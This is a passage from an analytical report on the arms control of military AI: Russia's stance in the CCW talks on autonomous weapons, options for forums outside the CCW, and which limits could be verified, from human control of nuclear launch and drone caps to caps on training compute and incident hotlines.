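Because Russia refused, several other states did not have to say what they would have accepted. On the scale used earlier for the mine talks, from 0 for no limit to 10 for a total ban, if Russia will accept only 2, the result is 2 whether the United States would accept 3 or 9, and the United States does not have to object openly. Türkiye had said in September that it did not want the talks to lead to a treaty. Had Russia accepted the two o'clock text, Türkiye would have had to object openly or give way. The outcome does not show whether Türkiye would have objected, or whether India, Israel and the United States would have joined it.

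States can hide behind Russia only to a limited extent. The seven governments behind the most ambitious proposal know roughly which states did so, and each state has to cast its own vote in the General Assembly.

### Why Russia refused

Delegates heard in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to "negotiations" of any kind. This may well have been true, but Moscow had time to change his instructions if it wanted to. A majority had asked for negotiations at the start of September, and Schialer's draft had been public for more than three weeks. Negotiators often say that their capital won't let them compromise because the other side then makes the concessions, and here the other side made a series of them in one night.

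Principle does not fully explain Russia's conduct either. Russia has consistently held that existing law is enough, and its delegate said in September that this view was "unchanged". But if that were its only reason, Russia could have spent Monday explaining the view in front of the cameras instead of arguing about who could watch. Its own treaty proposals on cybercrime and space weapons are further evidence that it has other reasons.

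Delay explains Russia's conduct better. Russia can gain from every year without a rule, because its engineers are still testing drones that choose their own targets and do not yet know how useful they will be. A government in that position will not want to agree to a limit, even a mild one that it might accept later. Most likely, Moscow had decided against a binding limit for now, and the procedural disputes and missing instructions helped it avoid saying so too often. This is an inference from Russia's actions, as no Russian official has explained the decision in those terms.

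Russia could have vetoed any mandate, but in the end it accepted one, as it had accepted the experts' report in September. Simple obstruction does not explain this. Russia has also said that discussing autonomous weapons in any other forum would be "counterproductive". If the talks had ended with nothing, the majority would have had little reason to stay in a body where Russia has a veto. Moscow apparently conceded just enough to keep them there. If so, the possibility of a treaty elsewhere already has some influence on Russia, though only enough to get it to accept a vague mandate.

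### Leaving the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about limiting these weapons will now have to work elsewhere. One possibility is the Ottawa method, in which willing governments write a treaty by themselves. Another is the General Assembly, which can start negotiations by a vote. It did so for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* adds that regional groups in Latin America and Africa have been issuing joint statements supporting regulation, and their member states could be the first to join an outside process.

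The Arms Trade Treaty offers a less drastic model. Governments, including the great powers, negotiated it under a consensus rule until Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text in March 2013. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, the United States signed but never ratified, and Russia stayed out. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if the experts have written a text worth voting on by then, but Russia and the United States have strong reasons to prevent the experts from producing one.

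The UN also holds talks on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that participants at a 2026 session in Geneva discussed options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges, but did not reach consensus. A political commitment is not necessarily easier to get. CIGI notes that China, Israel, Russia and the United States had all refused to sign a joint declaration by early 2026.

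Whether to leave now depends on what waiting costs. Suppose that a protocol with the great powers in it would be worth 10 to the treaty's supporters, and a treaty without them 3. If supporters leave now, they get 3. If they stay until 2028, they get 10 with probability π, and otherwise leave late and get 3 − c, where c is the cost of the delay. Staying is at least as good when

10π + (3 − c)(1 − π) ≥ 3, that is, π ≥ c/(7 + c).

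If c is 1, a chance of one in eight is enough to justify staying. If autonomous drones will be standard equipment by 2028 and a late treaty would be worthless, c is 3, and the chance has to be at least 30 per cent. After the night of 20 November, few people in Geneva would have estimated it that high. The calculation also shows why a small concession from Moscow can keep the others in the talks for years.

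Governments could begin talks outside the CCW while the experts continue in Geneva. But that would take diplomats and money, and Panama has already questioned the value of more expert meetings without a mandate to negotiate, proposing to cut them to five days a year. It would also divide the majority. South Africa wants a treaty but has warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, because the great powers are in it. South Korea and India, which are less enthusiastic about a treaty, have given similar warnings about separate forums. Brazil still thinks the CCW offers the best path but says that the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed". An outside process would need large states like Brazil and South Africa far more than it would need Austria or Ireland, which would probably join immediately.

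## Which limits on military AI could be checked

The CCW has no inspectors, so a protocol on autonomous weapons may well have none either. How much that matters depends on what the protocol limits. Satellites can count large drone aircraft on a runway, but they can't show whether a small drone's software picks its own targets, or what a computer does inside a nuclear command post.

### Two measures of how hard a technology is to inspect

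Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 study of dual-use technology helps explain these differences. They measured how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses have integrated it into their other work. If the uses look alike, satellites are not enough and inspectors have to examine the technology up close. If the technology is also widely integrated, those inspectors will see much besides what they came to check. In the earlier example of two rivals, similar-looking uses make it harder to reach the required chance of detection, p, and wide integration raises k, the harm from exposed secrets.

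The two scholars scored modern weapons technologies on both measures and compared the scores with the record of arms control. Cooperation was least likely where a technology's military uses were hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and the technology was also widely integrated. Either problem alone is easier to manage. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks much like one that enriches it for bombs, but a country has only a few such plants, and inspectors can visit them without touring its other industries. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are few weapons technologies to compare and scoring them takes judgement.

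Most military AI has both problems. The same kind of image-recognition software can count cars in a car park or find tanks in a wood, and armies use AI for everything from logistics to artillery. Negotiators can instead limit something more visible that AI depends on, such as an airframe or a data centre, or settle for a rule that nobody would gain much by breaking. The table gives rough judgements.

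| Limit | What outsiders could see | What inspectors would expose | Time to break out | Russia's likely view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person must decide on nuclear launch | Almost nothing | Weak points in nuclear command | Unknown, and probably unnoticed | Could accept |
| No machine targeting of people | Wreckage and video, after an attack | Targeting software | Hours | Opposed |
| A cap on large uncrewed aircraft and ships | Most of them | Bases and some designs | Months or years | Perhaps, after a ceasefire |
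| A cap on small drones | Very little | Factories and positions of units | Days | Opposed |
| A cap on training the largest models | Large data centres | Models and secret computing work | About a month | Mixed |

### A person must decide on nuclear launch

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes a November 2024 promise by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's governments to "maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment, and it covered only the decision itself. Governments could still use software to analyze satellite data and warn a president of incoming missiles. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. A rule about launch decisions would not have prevented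 that report. The resolution also quotes a broader British and French policy of keeping people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. This wording covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is loose enough to let software choose every target once a general has approved a campaign. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions.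 Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

In its 2025 resolution the General Assembly demanded human control over the whole of nuclear command, control and communications. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect, but made reporting voluntary and created no means of checking. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either voted against or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

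Britain and France opposed a text that cites their own policy of human control, and the United States objected more generally to international rules on AI, so these votes do not show that the governments want machines to launch missiles. On the same day, the United States voted against a resolution, passed by 167 to 5, that mainly arranged informal discussions of military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an American warning that this could lead to a "global governance regime". Russia also voted against both texts.

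Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's limitations. That divide was evident again at a UN conference on 4 December 2026, when the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

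Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin last revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. That implies human control, though the Assembly cited declarations about AI from the other four powers but none from Russia.

The Soviet-built Perimeter system is the hardest case for such a rule. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a reply. Their engineers considered a fully automatic response but built a more cautious system. The leadership switches Perimeter on in a crisis. If its sensors then detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory and the links to the General Staff fail, the authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker. They can fire command rockets, which fly across the country and radio launch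 orders to the missiles below. In 2011 General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

As Hoffman describes it, Perimeter would comply with the rule, because people take the last step. But no foreigner can confirm that the officers are still there, and Moscow has a good reason not to let anyone look, because an enemy who understood how Perimeter recognises an attack could try to blind or fool it. So k is extremely high and p is close to zero, which rules out a verified deal in Coe and Vaynman's model.

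A promise not to let software launch nuclear weapons might hold even without verification, because few leaders would gain by breaking it. A ruler who lets software launch them gives up personal control, and a country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate without hurrying. Leaders are more tempted to break the promise when they think they have only minutes to respond. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, warned in November that fast AI could shorten the time for deliberation in a crisis. If so, AI could make the promise more useful but harder to keep.

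Russia has accepted this sort of promise before. In January 1994, Boris Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify that the other had complied, and either could reload the old targets within minutes. The agreement improved relations but had little other effect.

Slightly stronger wording would require Moscow to give up more. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that nuclear powers also renounce uncrewed platforms for nuclear weapons. Russia has been testing one, a nuclear-powered underwater drone called Poseidon. After a person launched it, it would travel for thousands of kilometres. Outsiders could check this limit fairly well, because the drone needs a special submarine and its own facilities on shore. But Putin has presented Poseidon as part of Russia's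 answer to American missile defences, so he would want something in return for giving it up.

### Rules on what a drone may attack

A rule against machine targeting of people would let armies keep their drones but forbid one way of using them. Inspectors could not check compliance by looking at the aircraft, because a Molniya drone that follows the vehicle its pilot has chosen can have the same wings, camera and computer as one that searches for vehicles by itself.

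Reading the software would be of limited help. The detector in such a drone draws boxes around objects in the camera picture and labels them. Standard collections of training pictures include a label for people, and a careful engineer would want to keep it, because the drone has to recognise people to avoid them. The breach would be in the instruction for what to do when that label appears. A programmer could change that instruction in minutes, and a unit could load the new version before its next flight.

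Armies also have good reason to hide the software. An enemy who knew which shapes a drone recognises and what confidence level triggers an attack could design camouflage and decoys to defeat it. A government that let inspectors read the code before a war might have to replace it when the war began.

Most evidence would therefore come from wreckage after an attack, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a more systematic method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Each time a person ordered an attack, the control station would save a record of the video and the operator's commands. The army would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code computed from it, called a hash. Nobody can work out the record from its hash, and altering the record later would change the hash. If a government complained about a strike,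 the army would hand over only the record of that strike, and investigators would check it against the hash.

This would greatly reduce k, since investigators would see only the disputed attacks. It would also work for drones that lose their radio link, because the station would record the pilot's choice before the link failed. But a soldier who clicked "approve" on everything the software suggested would leave perfect records. And if an army refused to produce a record, outsiders could not tell whether it was hiding a violation or protecting a military secret.

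Russia wants each state to decide for itself what human control means, so it has little reason to accept either the rule or the records. Prosecutors could also use such records in war-crimes cases.

### Numbers, places and types

Governments could instead limit what armies deploy. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, allowed each of the two Cold War blocs 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals. It also capped artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and inspectors visited bases to count the weapons. Russia complained for years about the limits on forces in its border regions, suspended its participation in 2007 and left the treaty in 2023.

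A similar cap could cover large uncrewed aircraft, ships and submarines, because satellites can see the runways, docks and big factories they need. Satellites can't see whether the software chooses targets, but a treaty could avoid that problem by counting every uncrewed aircraft above a certain size as autonomous. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear treaty that never came into force, had a similar rule. Once either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. Armies would object to giving up remotely piloted drones as well, but they could check one another without reading any code.

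None of this works for small drones. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones hidden in trucks and driven deep into Russia. If Russia's security services could not find these drones at home, foreign inspectors would hardly do better. Mass production further weakens a cap. At the 2024 rate of about 1.5 million drones a year, Russia's armed forces receive more than 4,000 a day, so they could exceed a cap of 10,000 within three days.

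Limits on where drones can fly may be more practical, since observers can report a drone in a forbidden zone without knowing how many its owner has. The Minsk memorandum of September 2014, an early attempt to stop the fighting in eastern Ukraine, banned combat aircraft and foreign drones from a buffer zone, except drones flown by international monitors. But observers can detect breaches only while both sides let them work, and the monitors' drones were soon jammed and shot at. The monitors lost one in October 2018 while it was watching a convoy near the Russian border.

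After a ceasefire, Russia might want a ban on deploying long-range drones within several hundred kilometres of the front, because Ukrainian drones have repeatedly hit its oil refineries and air bases. The ban would protect both countries, but Russia, which was launching thousands of long-range drones a month at Ukraine in 2025, would have to pull back its own launch sites. Until a ceasefire, neither army would let inspectors visit its drone units, because their positions are among the first things the other side wants to know.

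### A cap on training the largest models

Researchers have worked out verification in most detail for limits on computing power. A treaty could forbid developers to use more than a set number of calculations to train one model. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ such calculations a second, and achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that lower speed, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes 100,000 chips about 29 days. Those chips and their cooling need about 140 megawatts, and satellites can see the power lines and cooling plant of a site that size.

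Satellites can't detect what the chips are computing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the model in its memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs and later show inspectors that these account for the hashes. Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a country used 1 per cent of its million declared chips for a forbidden run and inspectors chose 300 chips at random, the chance that they would miss every chip used for the run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

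*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check a large data centre. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. If one method failed or a government tampered with it, the others might still catch a violation. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of this equipment. Ben Harack and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They think governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology.

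The transparency-security trade-off is serious here too, because a single data centre may hold a company's most valuable models and run secret work for an intelligence agency. Hashes and sealed monitoring equipment reduce what inspectors learn, but each government would still have to trust that the other side's equipment contained no hidden way to steal data. This problem resembles the dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk but is harder to solve.

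Inspectors also need to know where the chips are, which is easier than finding drones because very few factories can make the most advanced chips. But smuggling still matters. The $300 million worth of chips that reached Russia through India would be as many as 10,000 at about $30,000 each, enough to complete a run of 10²⁵ calculations in a month.

A government that decided to break the treaty would still have its data centres. It could expel the inspectors and finish a training run of 10²⁶ calculations within weeks, so six months' notice of withdrawal would mean little. Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap on computing over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer just under the cap could after two years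 train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing at the start.

None of these methods would have much effect on drones. Suppose a drone's detector needs 30 billion calculations to examine a picture and three times as many to learn from it, and that engineers train it on 100,000 pictures, 300 times each. The total is

3 × 30 billion × 100,000 × 300 = 2.7 × 10¹⁸.

One H100 could do this in about two hours. A cap of 10²⁶ calculations would be 37 million times too high to affect it. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a very strict treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²², but even these thresholds are far too high. The treaty would also require registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, but the drone engineers need only one. A cap low enough to stop them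 would also restrict university students and makers of doorbell cameras.

A cap on training could slow the development of models that may one day plan campaigns or break into networks, but it would not affect the weapons in Ukraine. Russia would lose little for now, but Moscow would object to being frozen in third place or lower. In November 2026 a UN committee passed a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the resolution deals with non-military AI. Vesti reported that Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat, summed up its message as AI for everyone, and that the drafters stressed that AI must not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies. Moscow would probably want access to advanced chips or models in return for signing a cap.

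The United States and China would have to agree first, since they have most of the computing power. According to Asia Times (2026), their governments planned in July to discuss how to regulate powerful models that could reshape military power. But Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. A government that believes this has the same motive to wait as John Foster Dulles had in 1955. The United States already limits China's computing power through export controls, without accepting any limit on its own.

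### Hotlines and incident agreements

Governments that can't agree on limits can still try to prevent accidents through steps that diplomats call confidence-building measures. These include hotlines, advance notice of exercises and visits by observers, and they usually don't restrict any weapons.

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' short descriptions of the channel, neither of which defines an incident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the leaders' summit produced no formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts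 valued the new working groups mainly because the groups might stop disputes from escalating. Russia is not part of these arrangements.

A hotline is useful only if someone answers it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 has a better record. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and sometimes bumping into one another, so the two navies agreed on signals and safe distances and met every year to go through complaints. They needed no inspectors because each captain could see what the other ship did.

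Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. If an uncrewed boat strayed into another country's waters, its owner could call to explain that it had malfunctioned, but an owner who had sent the boat deliberately would say the same. The explanation would be more convincing if the owner had deposited hashes of the boat's orders beforehand and then released the relevant record. Russia could join such an arrangement without giving up any weapons, and its ships and aircraft meet NATO's often enough for both sides to benefit.

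### Whether unverified rules reward the cheat

Sceptics of treaties object that a rule nobody can check binds only honest governments. An army that obeyed a ban on machine targeting would have fewer effective drones than an enemy that secretly ignored it, and might learn of the cheating only when it started to lose. The fear is reasonable, because the Soviet Union secretly ran a germ weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

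Supporters reply that states have rarely checked compliance with the rules of war in advance. Russia itself proposed the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive bullets but provided no inspectors. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas and germs, provided none either. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow compared how warring states behaved in the twentieth century and found that they tended to obey such rules when their enemies did, especially if both had ratified the treaty. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians, where individual soldiers can break the rules without orders. A ban on machine targeting would resemble the gas ban in that commanders decide which software their drones carry, but a gas attack is usually easier to recognise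 than an attack in which a machine chose the target.

Inspections don't guarantee compliance either. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a large inspectorate, but in 2024 the United States accused Russia, a member, of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops.

Rules on use also have an advantage over limits on possession, because a cheat has to break them in front of the enemy. Suppose each illegal attack has a 1 per cent chance of leaving proof. The chance that somebody has proof is then about 10 per cent after ten attacks, 63 per cent after 100 and over 99 per cent after 500. An army that used banned software often enough to change the course of a long war would probably get caught. In a surprise attack, however, thousands of drones could do their damage before anyone examined the first wreck.

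Detecting a violation matters only if it has consequences. Software can be deployed quickly, which helps the victim as well as the cheat. An army that has complied but kept its own targeting software ready can load it within days of finding proof, so the cheat's advantage is brief. A ban on development would remove that protection, which is a reason to limit only use.

The Geneva Protocol worked in much this way. The Soviet Union joined it in 1928 but reserved the right to stop observing it toward any enemy that broke it, and Britain and France made similar reservations. In the Second World War, Germany and its main European enemies all had large stocks of poison gas, and none of them used it against the others on the battlefield. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

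Modern humanitarian treaties generally do not let a state drop their protections for people because an enemy has dropped them, so a protocol on machine targeting would need to allow this explicitly. Many campaigners would dislike a ban that depended on every army keeping the banned software in reserve. Moscow would find such a ban easier to sign than one on the software itself, though it still could not use its new drones against any enemy that kept the rule.
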